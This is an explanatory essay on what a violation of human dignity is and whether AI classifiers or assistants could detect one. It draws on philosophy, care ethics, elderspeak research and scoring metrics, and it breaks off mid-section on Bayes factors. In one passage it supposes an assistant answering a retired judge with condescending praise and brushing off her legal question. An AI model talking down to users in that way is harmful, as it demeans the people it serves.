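# Can an AI tell when a person's dignity is being violated?

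## What is a violation of dignity, and what would recognising one involve?

Human dignity is the basic worth or standing that every person has equally, whatever their age, health, wealth or office. Constitutions and human rights treaties invoke it, and hospitals and employers promise to respect it. Torture and slavery are clear violations, but people can also be demeaned in ordinary conversation. Someone may praise them for doing what any adult can do, or talk about them in the third person while they are in the room, without using a rude word. Much of this talk now goes through software. Online platforms decide which posts to hide using toxicity classifiers, which are programs trained to score text for rudeness, insults, threats or hate. People also ask about their health, money and families using assistants built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text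 and can answer questions, classify text and explain their answers in words. Whether such programs can tell when someone is being demeaned, either by another person or by the program's own reply, depends first on what counts as a violation of dignity.

In one invented case, two former colleagues are visiting a retired judge, aged eighty-four, in her nursing home. A care worker comes for the tray, sees the empty plate and says with a big smile, "Good girl, we ate all our dinner!" The visitors look at the floor, even though the worker likes the judge, nobody has sworn, threatened or lied, and the judge ate what she wanted.

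Calling the woman a "girl" treats her as some seventy years younger than she is. "Good" grades her for eating, which places the worker above her, as a parent is above a toddler. "We" presents the eating as something they did together, though the worker ate nothing. Other people are listening, so she must either accept the praise or make a fuss in front of them. The words alone cannot explain the offence, since a tennis partner of her own age could once have called out "good girl!" after a winning volley without offending her. An account of dignity ought to explain the difference.

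### Worth and standing

Many people think of dignity as a worth that each person has, which nobody gave them and nobody can take away. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 opens with the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. But Remy Debes finds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* entry, that the word mostly meant rank until about 1830–1850, and that neither it nor its Latin and French relatives had a settled use before then for an unearned worth of all persons.

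Philosophers usually trace the idea of inherent worth to Immanuel Kant. His *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) contrasts things that have a value, and so can be substituted, with whatever is "above all value, and therefore admits of no equivalent". For Kant, persons have dignity because they are autonomous, meaning that they can give themselves the moral laws they obey. He concludes that we have a duty to treat people never merely as means, but always also as ends.

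Kant can explain why the care worker owes the judge anything at all, but he has more trouble explaining what was wrong in the incident with the tray. The worker did not use the judge as a tool, and on Kant's view the judge's worth is unchanged. A Kantian may reply that speaking to a rational agent as if to a child fails to treat her as a lawgiver. That reply has some merit, but it already depends on how one person ranks another. Nursing homes raise another problem for Kant's view. If dignity rests on a capacity for rational agency, then whatever destroys the capacity probably destroys the dignity too, as Debes notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a resident with advanced dementia would have no dignity left to violate.

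On the rival view, dignity is a social standing that other people can lower. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, arrives at this view by starting from examples of violations. In one, a thief steals Sheila's locked bicycle from outside her office. The thief has wronged her and violated her property rights, but few would call this an assault on her human dignity. Now suppose that Sheila is disabled, that the bicycle was custom-built for her at great cost and is her only independent transport, and that the thief planned the theft to deprive her of it. This does look like an attack on her dignity. Etinson's notes include a similar real case, in which Justin Levene, who is paraplegic, dragged himself through Luton Airport after baggage handlers lost his wheelchair, to show that his dignity was at issue.

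The comparison of the two thefts is inconclusive because the second also takes away far more of Sheila's freedom. Etinson therefore compares two killings. In one, a robber shoots a man in the chest during a struggle; in the other, he makes the man kneel and shoots him from behind. Both killings end the man's life and all his choices, and both violate his right to life, but the second is more obviously an offence against dignity. Theories that equate dignity with autonomy, or with rights that nobody may override, do not explain this difference well. Degradation explains it, because in the second killing the robber first puts the man beneath him. Etinson concludes that human dignity concerns people's basic status as equals, and that to violate it is to humiliate or degrade them.

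People can violate someone's dignity simply by holding them in contempt or by acting in ways that express contempt. They can also do it by stripping a person of the things that mark someone as respectable in their society, such as decent clothing or independence. Etinson argues that what an act expresses does not depend wholly on intention, because conventions give acts a public meaning. A man who tells a female colleague a sexist joke expresses disrespect for her even if he doesn't realise it. Similarly, a care worker who says "Good girl" to an old woman for finishing her meal may feel no contempt, but the words still express disrespect. The woman has also already lost one mark of status, since she depends on others to bring her meals.

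The resident's former career as a judge makes her loss of status easier to see, but the dinner remark would be just as bad if she were a retired cleaner. Disobeying a judge in court damages her judicial dignity, which Etinson separates from human dignity. If the worker had merely failed to say "Your Honour", that would have concerned only the resident's rank as a judge, which she gave up years ago.

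Philosophers who share the standing view disagree about who lowers a person's standing. Avishai Margalit argues in *The Decent Society* that a society is decent when its institutions do not humiliate people. Landesman (1997) explains in his review, *Margalit, Avishai. The decent society*, that humiliating people means giving them sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. Margalit would ask about the home's training and staffing before one worker's manners. Suzy Killmister divides dignity into strands. Personal dignity depends on norms a person holds herself to, social dignity on norms her community thinks it ennobling to keep or debasing to break, and status dignity on belonging to a category, such as "human", whose members are due respectful treatment. The worker's remark offends against the judge's status dignity, and if she prizes composure but snaps at the worker, she also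 loses some personal dignity.

Linda Barclay, a Monash University philosopher who writes about healthcare, holds that people confer dignity on one another by following social norms for treating each other as equals, and that people lack it when others "routinely" treat them as social inferiors (quoted in BioEdge, *'Human dignity' is not 'useless'*). If a carer calls an adult patient "good girl" once, it may be a lapse rather than the routine treatment Barclay describes. A program that receives one message at a time cannot tell whether the carer said it once or says it at every meal.

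Conventions can be unjust. In a misogynistic society, for example, men may find it degrading to wash up. Etinson answers that these men lose a privilege but not their equality, while women whom custom confines to "lower" work do lose theirs. This rules out the worst results of relying on convention, but it is hard to apply because nobody has a list of what treating someone as an equal requires. The requirements vary with place and person. In some towns the shopkeeper calls every customer "love", which could sound condescending elsewhere. A resident who cannot cut up her own meat needs help that would insult a guest who can.

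Worth and standing are compatible accounts of dignity. As Debes explains, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that "dignity" can name both a rank that people have and the demand that others recognise it. People can have the rank even when others don't recognise it, just as a man can be legally free while being held in chains. Inherent worth then explains why the judge has a claim on the worker, and standing describes what the worker failed to give her. Standing is the useful idea for detecting violations, and it gives a working definition of a dignity violation as treatment that places a person beneath others or denies their standing as an equal.

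### Macklin's objection

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" that "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* explains her view that people at worst use the word as a slogan in place of an argument, and otherwise use it to restate a principle that already has a clearer name. For instance, people who speak of dignity at the end of life want patients to decide about life-sustaining treatment, which is autonomy. Elsewhere the word means confidentiality, or a ban on abusive and discriminatory practices.

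In the example of the judge's dinner, the worker overrode none of her choices, did not treat her without consent and disclosed no secret. If respecting people means respecting their decisions, the remark was not disrespectful. According to BioEdge, Barclay concludes that one can respect people's autonomy and still fail to treat them with dignity. She adds that people whom others regularly treat as inferiors are more vulnerable to maltreatment. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* makes the same point using voluntary slavery and dire poverty. If dignity required only respect for autonomy, neither would in itself infringe anyone's dignity, and only some libertarians would accept that.

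A French case that Etinson discusses is less comfortable for defenders of dignity. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld a municipal ban on "dwarf-tossing" despite the objections of Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who took part willingly and for pay. The court held that using a disabled person as a projectile undermines human dignity. The concept is plainly not redundant here, since it overrode Wackenheim's autonomy. But a court that overrules a competent adult about his own job in the name of dignity treats him in a way he could reasonably find demeaning. Anyone who builds a detector of dignity violations faces the same problem.

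Macklin could still stretch "respect for persons" to cover talking to adults as adults, and the disagreement would then be mostly about words. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate she started, grants that "dignity" is vague and open to sloganeering, but observes that "autonomy" and "respect for persons" are no better off. The choice does matter for designing a classifier, because a program that looks for coercion, missing consent and breaches of privacy will miss the dinner remark. It would need to look for lowered standing separately, whatever the term used. Lay raters in one psychological experiment also distinguished dignity from respect.

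Some replies to Macklin work badly for the frailest residents. Killmister once defined dignity as "the inherent capacity for upholding one's principles". *Dignity as recognition respect* points out that on this definition infants have no dignity in the proper sense, though they still count morally. The same seems to hold for a resident in late dementia. Defining dignity as standing avoids this problem, because other people can raise or lower a resident's standing however little she can still reason. Care ethics also addresses her case directly, since it starts from relations of dependence.

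### Being humiliated and feeling humiliated

The judge might hear only the word "dinner", laugh at the remark because she has long been fond of the worker, or lie awake over it, but the remark is the same in each case. We therefore need to distinguish the humiliated state from felt humiliation. The humiliated state is the fact of having been degraded, whether or not the person feels it. Felt humiliation is the painful emotion of being demeaned, exposed or put down. Either can occur without the other. A touchy guest may feel humiliated by a harmless joke, and a surgical team may mock an anaesthetised patient who feels nothing. The English High Court considered the case of an unconscious patient in a 2005 decision that Etinson quotes. It ruled that treatment can be degrading without the victim's awareness if it would seem so by "the standard of right-thinking bystanders".

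Philosophers disagree about how a violation of dignity is connected to the feeling of humiliation. Margalit ties humiliation to having a sound reason to feel humiliated. Daniel Statman, in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect*, argues that accounts based on a special human dignity are too "philosophical" and too far from psychological reality. He focuses on the subjective experience instead, but thinks that feeling humiliated is often unwarranted when nobody meant to humiliate. On that reasoning, the judge who lies awake does feel humiliated but has weak grounds for feeling that way.

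Etinson criticises both men. If humiliation is whatever people experience as humiliating, nobody can take a remark the wrong way or suffer an affront without knowing it. Margalit's "sound reason" oddly implies that Sheila would have reason to feel humiliated by the theft, when the thief is the one who ought to feel ashamed. Etinson leans towards the view that the victim may fittingly feel humiliated but is under no rational pressure to. This fits the judge's case, since she is entitled to mind but would not be mistaken if she laughed.

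Anyone who tests a detector needs a reference label, which is the answer, given by a person or set by the test's design, against which the detector is scored. Who should supply that label depends on whether the test concerns felt humiliation or the humiliated state. The judge herself is the best witness to the first, and a bystander who knows the scene and its conventions is the best witness to the second. Strangers who see only the sentence "Good girl, we ate all our dinner!", without the speaker or setting, are poorly placed to assess either, and might reasonably suppose that a parent was talking to a child.

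### Kinds of lowering, and five tasks

Several narrower terms describe some of the ways dignity is violated. Condescension is speech that treats the listener as less able or less important than the speaker, often in a kind tone; the dinner remark is a pure case. Paternalism is limiting or steering a competent person's choices for that person's own good, as when the home stops serving the judge her evening sherry because she would sleep better without it. Stigma is a social mark that lowers a person's status through stereotype, prejudice and discrimination, as when a visitor hears that the judge has early dementia and starts putting his questions to her daughter. Dehumanisation is denying that a person or group has full human qualities, and staff move towards it when they call residents who need help at meals "the feeders". These often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A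 manager can withdraw the sherry courteously, which is paternalism without condescension, and the care worker can coo over the judge while leaving every decision to her, which is condescension without paternalism.

To "recognise" any of these is to do several different things:

1. Noticing that something in an exchange lowers someone. The dinner remark has to stand out from a hundred other cheerful sentences.
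2. Naming the kind. It is condescension, and a moderator who files it under hate speech will apply the wrong remedy.
3. Identifying who does it to whom. The worker lowers the judge, and the visitors are witnesses. If the judge later quotes the remark in a letter of complaint, the same words appear and she demeans nobody by writing them.
4. Predicting how it lands. She might be amused, angry or ashamed, and a sensible forecast draws on what one knows of her and leaves room for error.
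5. Responding well. If her daughter asks an assistant what to do, it might suggest finding out what her mother wants and having a quiet word with the worker. "Your poor mother!" would add pity to the injury.

A system that does one of these tasks well may do the others badly. A crude filter could flag the remark only because it contains the word "girl". A language model could explain the insult fluently when asked but never mention it otherwise.

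The program may face these tasks as a bystander, reading a forum thread or the transcript of a phone call between people, or as the speaker, when the replies are its own. Suppose the judge asks an assistant about a clause in her care contract, and the assistant congratulates her on a super question and tells her not to worry about the legal bits. Working out who did it to whom is then trivial, but noticing the violation may be harder because the program is checking its own text.

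Etinson's account gives some reason to doubt that software must have attitudes to express before it can demean anyone. On that account, public meaning does not depend on the speaker's intentions. Etinson also rejects the claim that only humans can humiliate, although he is discussing illness there, not machines. Even if software cannot demean anyone, the company using it has still sent a retired judge a message fit for a six-year-old.

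### How to read the scores

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 remarks, of which 50 are demeaning according to the reference labels. A detector flags 60 remarks, 30 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning | 30 | 20 |
| Not demeaning | 30 | 920 |

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 30 out of 60, or 0.50. Recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds, is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that are right, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. A detector that flags nothing would also reach 95%, because it would get the 950 harmless remarks right, but its recall would be zero.

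F1 can also mislead. Researchers often build test sets in which half the items are demeaning, which raises the score. On 500 demeaning and 500 harmless remarks, the same detector, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms (30 in 950, or about 3%), will catch 300 cases and raise about 16 false alarms. Precision rises to 0.95 and F1 to about 0.74, though the detector has not improved. Some papers also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for demeaning remarks and the F1 for harmless ones. In the original example the harmless class scores about 0.97, so macro-F1 is 0.76, which hides that the detector misses two violations in five.

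All these figures take the reference labels for granted, and the labels usually come from people who disagree. Raw agreement misleads in the same way as accuracy. Suppose that two raters read the 1,000 remarks, each marks 50 as demeaning, and they coincide on only 25. They still agree on 950 remarks, or 95%, because both pass over nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

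kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater marked 5% of remarks at random, they would agree 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

When raters use a scale, such as 1 to 7 for how demeaning a remark is, researchers tend to report an intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the remarks, rather than from differences between raters or noise. The figure is higher for the average of a panel than for one rater, because the raters' individual differences partly cancel out. If it is 0.40 for single raters, it is about 0.77 for the average of five. A panel can therefore give the dinner remark a stable label even when its members disagree widely.

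Low agreement between raters may mean that they were careless or that the instructions were poor. The raters may also have answered different questions, with one asking whether the worker had treated the judge as inferior and another asking whether the judge would mind.

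## What does care ethics say about dignity and its loss?

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from the fact that people need looking after. In *Degrees of Care*, Bennett (2023) traces it to the work of Sara Ruddick, Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s, which drew largely on women's experience. Care ethicists begin with a relationship, often an unequal one that nobody chose, and ask how well the people in it notice and respond to each other's needs. A nursing home is therefore an ordinary case for care ethics, but a difficult one for Kantians, who usually begin with an adult who can reason and choose.

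### Attention and response

Noddings (2012) argues in *The caring relation in teaching* that care takes two people. The carer first pays attention, trying to learn what the other person is going through. Her energy then begins to flow towards that person's aims, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. Next she responds, and if she cannot or will not give what the other person wants, she still has to answer in a way that keeps them talking. Finally, the person cared for shows that they have received the care, perhaps only by nodding or getting on with a task.

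Noddings distinguishes the needs people express from the needs others assume they have. Some teachers work very hard to meet needs their pupils never expressed, and pupils remember them for saying "Some day you'll thank me for this!" The worker who said "Good girl, we ate all our dinner!" to the retired judge made a similar mistake by assuming that an old woman who clears her plate needs encouragement. Perhaps the worker would enjoy such cheerfulness herself, but Noddings would not accept that as an excuse, because she thinks we should treat others as they would like to be treated, even if we would want something different in their place.

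In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, the political scientist Joan Tronto (2016) divides care into four phases and ties each to a moral quality. The first, "caring about", means noticing a need and takes attentiveness. In the second, "caring for", someone accepts responsibility for meeting the need. The third, caregiving, is the work itself and takes competence. In the fourth, care-receiving, someone finds out how the care went, which takes responsiveness. The judge's home does well on the first three. Somebody noticed that the judge could not carry a tray, the manager put a worker on the rota, and the dinner arrived. But nobody asked the judge how the care went, and the worker decided that herself.

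Tronto would not blame only the worker. She thinks carers always risk paternalism because they come to believe they know best what others need. *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) lists seven warning signs of an institution that cares badly. One is that people who depend on care have no say in it because others assume they are incompetent. Her example is that people speak to wheelchair users as if they were children. In such places, staff tend to see a resident's suggestions as obstruction. If the judge objected to "good girl", staff might describe her in her notes as difficult. Tronto's remedy is to give staff and residents a regular chance, during paid working hours, to argue about what people need.

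Care ethicists disagree about how far the recipient's response determines whether an act is care. For Noddings and Eva Feder Kittay, an act is not yet care unless the other person receives it as care. Tronto lets well-placed observers decide, particularly when the recipient cannot respond. Bennett sides with Tronto. He argues that a response can take so many forms that a carer could hardly know what would count, and that the stricter condition makes care all or nothing when it plainly comes in degrees. He also quotes Noddings's concession that people who feel no care may still respond as if they did, through "ethical heroism". The judge's smile is therefore only weak evidence that she welcomed the remark, since she could be smiling out of good manners or because she will need the same worker's help to get to the toilet at nine o'clock.

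### Dependence and worth

"Dependent" is often an insult. Kittay recalls in *Dependency* that when the American presidential candidate Mitt Romney called 47% of the population dependent in 2012, he seemed to cause enough offence to affect the election. Many disability activists have responded to the stigma of dependence by redefining independence. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, took it to mean making your own decisions, even if someone else does the physical work. On her view, an assistant who washes and dresses you is rather like a prosthesis.

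Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, acknowledges that this movement won a great deal, but she has two objections to its ideal. The ideal makes the assistant a mere instrument of somebody else's independence, and it leaves out people who cannot make the decisions. Kittay's daughter Sesha is one of them. She has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, cannot speak or wash herself, and will always need full-time care. She also loves music, food and company.

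Sesha moved into a small group home when she was thirty-two. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay describes how staff there wheeled her from the bathroom to her bedroom wrapped in a towel, along a corridor where male residents might pass. The agency's director saw this, called it an offence to Sesha's dignity, and had an equipment room at the back of the house turned into a more private bedroom. Kittay admired the decision but wondered what exactly the director had seen, since other people handle Sesha's body all day and she may not have minded the corridor.

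Kittay considers that Sesha may have had a preference she could not express, felt a vague discomfort, or grown so used to being handled that it no longer troubled her. In any of these cases, the director can say that she respected the choice Sesha would have made. But Sesha may be incapable of this kind of shame, in which case either she had no dignity to offend or dignity does not rest on choice. Kittay takes the second view, on which Sesha was in the humiliated state in the corridor without feeling humiliated. The director later told Kittay that she had been thinking of a state institution where she worked around 1960. Staff there marched ten or twelve naked men at a time into a large room and hosed them down.

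Accounts based on rational autonomy base dignity on some property of the individual. Kittay thinks any such property will exclude somebody. Even Martha Nussbaum's generous list of human capabilities includes practical reasoning and political life, so Nussbaum has to call a life like Sesha's tragic. Kittay bases dignity on relationships instead. Everyone who survives infancy does so because another person took responsibility for them, so Kittay calls each of us "some mother's child", where the mother can be a man or unrelated to the child. Someone who degrades Sesha also slights the people whose care made her who she is. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held similarly argues that ties to others partly make us who we are, and she places justice within a wider network of caring relations.

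Kittay's theory makes worth depend on other people's willingness to care, which an account of equal dignity ought to avoid. Kittay accepts that a newborn whom nobody in the community would have been willing to care for would not yet have equal dignity, only a weaker kind that belongs to the human group. Miller (2017), in *Reconsidering Dignity Relationally*, denies that care confers worth. She separates status dignity, the inherent worth that nobody can give or remove, from performative dignity, which concerns how people acknowledge that worth in the way they treat others and themselves.

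Miller considers basing status dignity on the capacity to care, but rejects this because some people with severe impairments lack it. She instead bases it on the fact that human beings stand in relations with one another. She tests this idea on an imagined last man on earth who has lost all memory of other people, and concludes that he has no dignity. That is hard to accept, because he can still think and suffer. It suggests that relationships explain how people lose standing better than they explain why people have worth.

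Miller's account of performative dignity is more useful for judging the dinner remark. A carer can meet someone's need in a way that lowers that person in her own eyes or in other people's, as when the judge got her dinner and a put-down in the same visit. Miller holds that how a carer meets a need matters as much as meeting it. Good care can dignify a person when the carer learns what she is trying to do and helps her do it.

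Critics have worried that care ethicists model all care on a mother's care for her child. The dinner remark shows why this worry is reasonable, since the worker did talk like a mother. Kittay grants that the model may not suit disabled adults and their paid carers, but she thinks it is also a mistake to pretend that everyone is equally strong. If the home treated the judge as if she were as robust as she was at fifty, it would leave her tray in the kitchen and she would go without the help she needs. Kittay wants attentive and cooperative relations between people of unequal power, and thinks that those who recognise only autonomy can offer only paternalism when autonomy fails. On this view, the judge is still the worker's equal even though she needs help with the tray.

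### What patients and residents report

Health researchers have tried to make dignity observable. Their work builds on *The Varieties of Dignity* (2004), in which the Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt distinguished four kinds. *Menschenwürde* (German for "human dignity") is the equal worth that people keep as long as they live. Dignity of merit comes with an office or an achievement, and dignity of moral stature with one's own good conduct. Dignity of identity is tied to a person's integrity and sense of who she is, and illness, age or other people can damage it. The dinner remark damages the judge's dignity of identity, because a woman who spent decades deciding other people's cases hears someone grade her for eating. It does not affect her *Menschenwürde* and has little to do with her merit or conduct.

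In *A taxonomy of dignity* (2009), Nora Jacobson, a health researcher in Toronto, analysed 64 interviews with people marginalised by their health or social position, people who provide services to them, and people who work on health and human rights. The violations of dignity she identified include rudeness, indifference, condescension, dismissal, intrusion, labelling and exclusion. A filter for insults would catch rudeness but miss most of the others, which people can carry out in polite language.

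Jacobson also wrote that violations are likely when one person is vulnerable, the other is hostile, prejudiced or impatient, and their power is unequal. Hierarchical and hurried settings increase the risk. The judge is vulnerable and the worker has power over her day, but the worker bears her no ill will, so a detector that looked for hostility would miss the remark.

The best-known tool for measuring people's sense of dignity comes from palliative care. Harvey Max Chochinov, a Canadian psychiatrist, and his colleagues first interviewed 50 people with terminal cancer about what supported or damaged their sense of dignity, and built a model from the answers. They then turned the model's themes into 22 items and put them to 211 palliative patients. About 87% said that a lack of respect or understanding from others affected or could affect their sense of dignity, and the same number said this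 about feeling like a burden.

This work led to the *Patient Dignity Inventory* (2008), a 25-item questionnaire. Patients rate each item from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem). The items range from physical symptoms and anxiety to lost privacy, feeling like a burden, no longer feeling like oneself, and a lack of respect from others. Chochinov and colleagues tested it with 253 palliative patients. The answers were consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum) and fairly stable when patients answered again (a correlation of 0.85). The items fell into five groups: symptom distress, existential distress, dependency, peace of mind, and social support.

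The dependency group does not necessarily refute Kittay, though a philosopher seems badly placed to contradict patients who say that needing help in the toilet damages their dignity. The inventory measures distress, and people can feel diminished by something that does not lower their worth, particularly in a society that treats dependence as a disgrace. An earlier survey of 213 terminally ill cancer patients by Chochinov's group gives Kittay some support. Most of the patients felt that they still had their dignity, and only 16 reported that loss of dignity was a great concern. Those 16 had greater dependency needs and more psychological distress than the rest, so dependence does matter to how people feel.

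The inventory has a more practical limit for someone building a detector, because only a few of its items concern other people's conduct and none concerns a particular remark. A nurse can use it to discover that the judge feels disrespected, and can then ask her why. But a developer can't use it to decide whether "Good girl" should be labelled a violation, and it would provide no information if the judge had become too confused to fill it in.

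Research on elderspeak, the baby talk that people use with older adults, comes closer to the remark itself. Its usual signs are a high sing-song pitch, slow and simple sentences, pet names such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you". For *Elderspeak communication* (2009), the nursing researcher Kristine Williams and her colleagues coded 80 video recordings of care given to 20 nursing-home residents with dementia. The probability that a resident resisted care, for example by pushing the worker away, was 0.55 after elderspeak and 0.26 after normal talk.

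Those figures do not show that the baby talk caused the resistance, since staff may use it more with residents who are already upset. Williams and colleagues reported better evidence in 2017 from a trial in thirteen nursing homes, some of which were randomly chosen to receive communication training. In the trained group, elderspeak fell from about 35% of the time to about 21%, and resistance fell from about 36% to about 21%. Residents with dementia, whom a questionnaire might miss, seem to have been objecting in the way they still could.

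Some adjustments for older listeners do help. In a 1999 experiment, Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden found that older adults followed instructions better when speakers added explanation and avoided nested clauses. High pitch, very short sentences and slow delivery did not help. A program that flags every simplified sentence spoken to an old person would therefore flag good communication along with bad.

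Carers can also show disrespect by keeping people too safe. In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, popularized the phrase "dignity of risk", meaning a right to take reasonable chances with one's own life. He had seen Scandinavian services that let disabled people use city streets and work with machinery, and he argued that carers who remove every danger also remove the chance to grow and to be taken seriously as an adult. If the judge's home withdraws her evening sherry to help her sleep, she loses a small pleasure and also her standing as someone who may decide to sleep badly. People can disagree about which risks are reasonable. The case is different if the sherry reacts with her heart tablets, or if she wants to smoke in a room with an oxygen cylinder, which would also endanger her neighbours.

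### Five facts the sentence leaves out

Care ethics and the health research suggest that, to tell whether the dinner remark demeaned the judge, a program would need at least five facts that the sentence doesn't include.

An AI would need to know the relationship between the speaker and the judge. If the speaker were her older sister, who has called her a good girl since they were children, the same words might be a family joke, and the judge could say them back. But she could hardly tell the care worker "Good girl, we carried our tray!" without insulting her. A fair rough test of whether two people are speaking as equals is whether the listener could say the same thing back without giving offence.

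The power gap explains why the judge may keep quiet. Kittay points out that carers control the smallest details of a dependent person's life, and the judge has good reason not to annoy someone who helps her wash. But the gap is not itself a violation. Jesenková (2025), in *The Relationship of Care and Power*, argues that inequality in care need not bring abuse of power, and emphasizes responsiveness. A detector that treated the gap alone as a violation would be useless, because it would flag every exchange between a nurse and a patient.

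The audience mattered in Sesha's case, where the director worried about who might be in the corridor, and it matters in the judge's case too. Her visitors knew her as someone a whole courtroom stood up for, and the worker treated her like a toddler in front of them. If the two women had been alone, the remark would still have been condescending, but the judge would not have had to watch her friends look at the floor.

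Whether the worker's remark violated the judge's dignity could depend on what the judge wanted. If she had lost a dangerous amount of weight after an operation and asked the staff to cheer whenever she finished a meal, the worker would be answering a need she had expressed, and "girl" would be at most a clumsy choice of word. An outsider with no record of that request would mistake the worker's kindness for an insult.

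The last fact is how she responded, both at the time and before. If she asked the staff last week to stop calling her a girl, the worker has ignored a plain request and the case is much worse. If she laughed, that is some evidence that she didn't mind, but people also laugh out of politeness, fear or habit. Kittay warns that some of the worst abuses accustom people to mistreatment, so an outsider has to judge for them. But Kittay also thinks outsiders' judgements are suspect when people have chosen the treatment and say they earn a living from it, as some performers in dwarf-tossing have. A detector has to weigh what the person says without always treating it as final.

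Some of these facts appear in a longer transcript or a care plan, but others are known only to the judge. A program that lacks them can still give a useful conditional answer, for instance that if a paid carer says this to an adult who has not invited it, the carer is talking down to her.

### Respect and recognition

Some philosophers doubt that a program should be involved in matters of dignity at all. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that a user who treats a current chatbot as a moral agent demeans herself. They start from the idea that people claim respect from one another, and borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, without appealing to his kindness, and he respects you by moving and apologising. Your demand makes sense only if he can understand that you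 have the authority to make it, so by making it you recognise him as a moral agent too. Current chatbots, they argue, have no moral attitudes and cannot return this recognition, so the user gives the chatbot authority over her and gets none over it. They compare her to the Roman senators whom Caligula, according to legend, wanted to take advice from his horse.

This argument is about the user's self-respect and does not address whether an AI can detect violations of dignity. A sceptic could easily extend it, though, by arguing that if dignity exists in an exchange between people who recognise each other, a program outside that exchange may not understand what it means to break it.

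The original argument works better for some uses than for others. The three philosophers think it harmless to ask a chatbot for the weather in Oslo, but troubling to ask it to rearrange a working week without neglecting family and friends, because that requires a view about what neglect is. Yet the user may only want a draft to correct, and she can use one without giving the program any authority over her. The argument is stronger for complaints, such as when a passenger wants a train company to refund her and also to acknowledge that it wronged her. A chatbot can arrange the refund, but if the philosophers are right about what chatbots lack, it can't acknowledge the wrong by saying "I'm very sorry".

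Context raises a separate difficulty. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call treating a person with dignity a "thick social practice", which requires knowing a good deal about the situation. They contrast it with a biometric check, a "thin technical act" that confirms only that someone is a particular human being, and they fear a society that replaces the practice with the check. A condescension score could be misused in the same way. A care home might run its staff's conversations through a classifier, report that 98% had passed, and stop asking residents how they are treated. People can supply at least some of the missing context, for instance by giving a chatbot a longer transcript, but that would not give it moral standing.

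The natural reply to the sceptic is that detecting a violation is a different task from respecting a person. A school bully knows which remark will make a classmate look small, yet has no respect for him. The care worker is fond of the judge but notices nothing wrong. In *Respectful Things*, Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues (2018) make a related distinction for household devices, between having respect for someone and performing the actions that normally show it. They think designers can aim at the actions even if no device ever respects anyone.

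The reply succeeds for noticing a violation, naming its kind and working out who lowered whom, because nothing in the reciprocity argument shows that these tasks require moral standing. Programs may still be unable to do them. The bully learned his skill among people who could humiliate him in turn, whereas a language model learns mostly from what people have written, and only tests can show whether that is enough. Predicting how someone will take a remark is harder for anyone, and the judge can always correct the prediction.

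The reply is weakest when it comes to responding. Suppose the judge's daughter complains to the home through its chatbot. The program could correctly classify the complaint as one about condescension and send it to the manager within seconds. If the home did nothing more, nobody would have acknowledged her complaint, and a person would still have to apologise. In *Caring in education*, Noddings describes a carer's attention as "not merely diagnostic", because the carer takes in what the other person feels and does not just measure her against a standard set in advance. A detector measures people's words against such a standard. It can alert the manager that someone needs attention, but the manager has to give it in person.

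Gathering the context could also intrude on the woman's privacy. To learn who was in the room, what she had asked for and how she usually reacts, a program might have to listen in her bedroom for weeks. Sesha's director, who rearranged a house so that people would not see a young woman in a towel, would probably have questioned putting a microphone in a bedroom.

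## Do people agree on when someone has been demeaned?

A detector's score depends on who supplies the reference labels. Suppose one of the judge's visitors thinks the care worker's remark demeaned the judge, and the other thinks the worker was only being friendly. A detector that flags the remark will be marked correct if the first visitor supplies the label and incorrect if the second does.

Some disagreement is only about where to draw the line. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a newcomer joined two returning annotators to label texts for stigma. The returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7% of the texts as stigma, and the newcomer marked 66.7%. The newcomer's agreement with the other two was only 0.08 and 0.11 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. A program that copied the 30.0% annotator perfectly would find at most 45%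 of the newcomer's cases.

### How much the victim's feelings count

People may also disagree because they know different things about the victim. In 2025 Milan Andrejević, Jakob Hohwy and Linda Barclay tested whether ordinary people connect dignity with humiliation, as Barclay and other recent philosophers do. They gave 71 adults in the United Kingdom 44 one-sentence stories in which someone treats another person offensively. In one, a doctor jokes that his patient is about as good at self-care as a baby. Participants rated each story from 1 (much more about respect) to 6 (much more about dignity).

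Each participant rated every story three times. In the first round, the wording left out the victim's feelings. In the later rounds, it included a final statement that the victim felt either humiliated or ashamed, or angry or irritated. The average rating was 3.45 with no emotion stated, 3.67 with humiliation and 3.39 with anger.

The researchers weighed these differences using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same results:

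Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is an effect ÷ probability of the results if there is none

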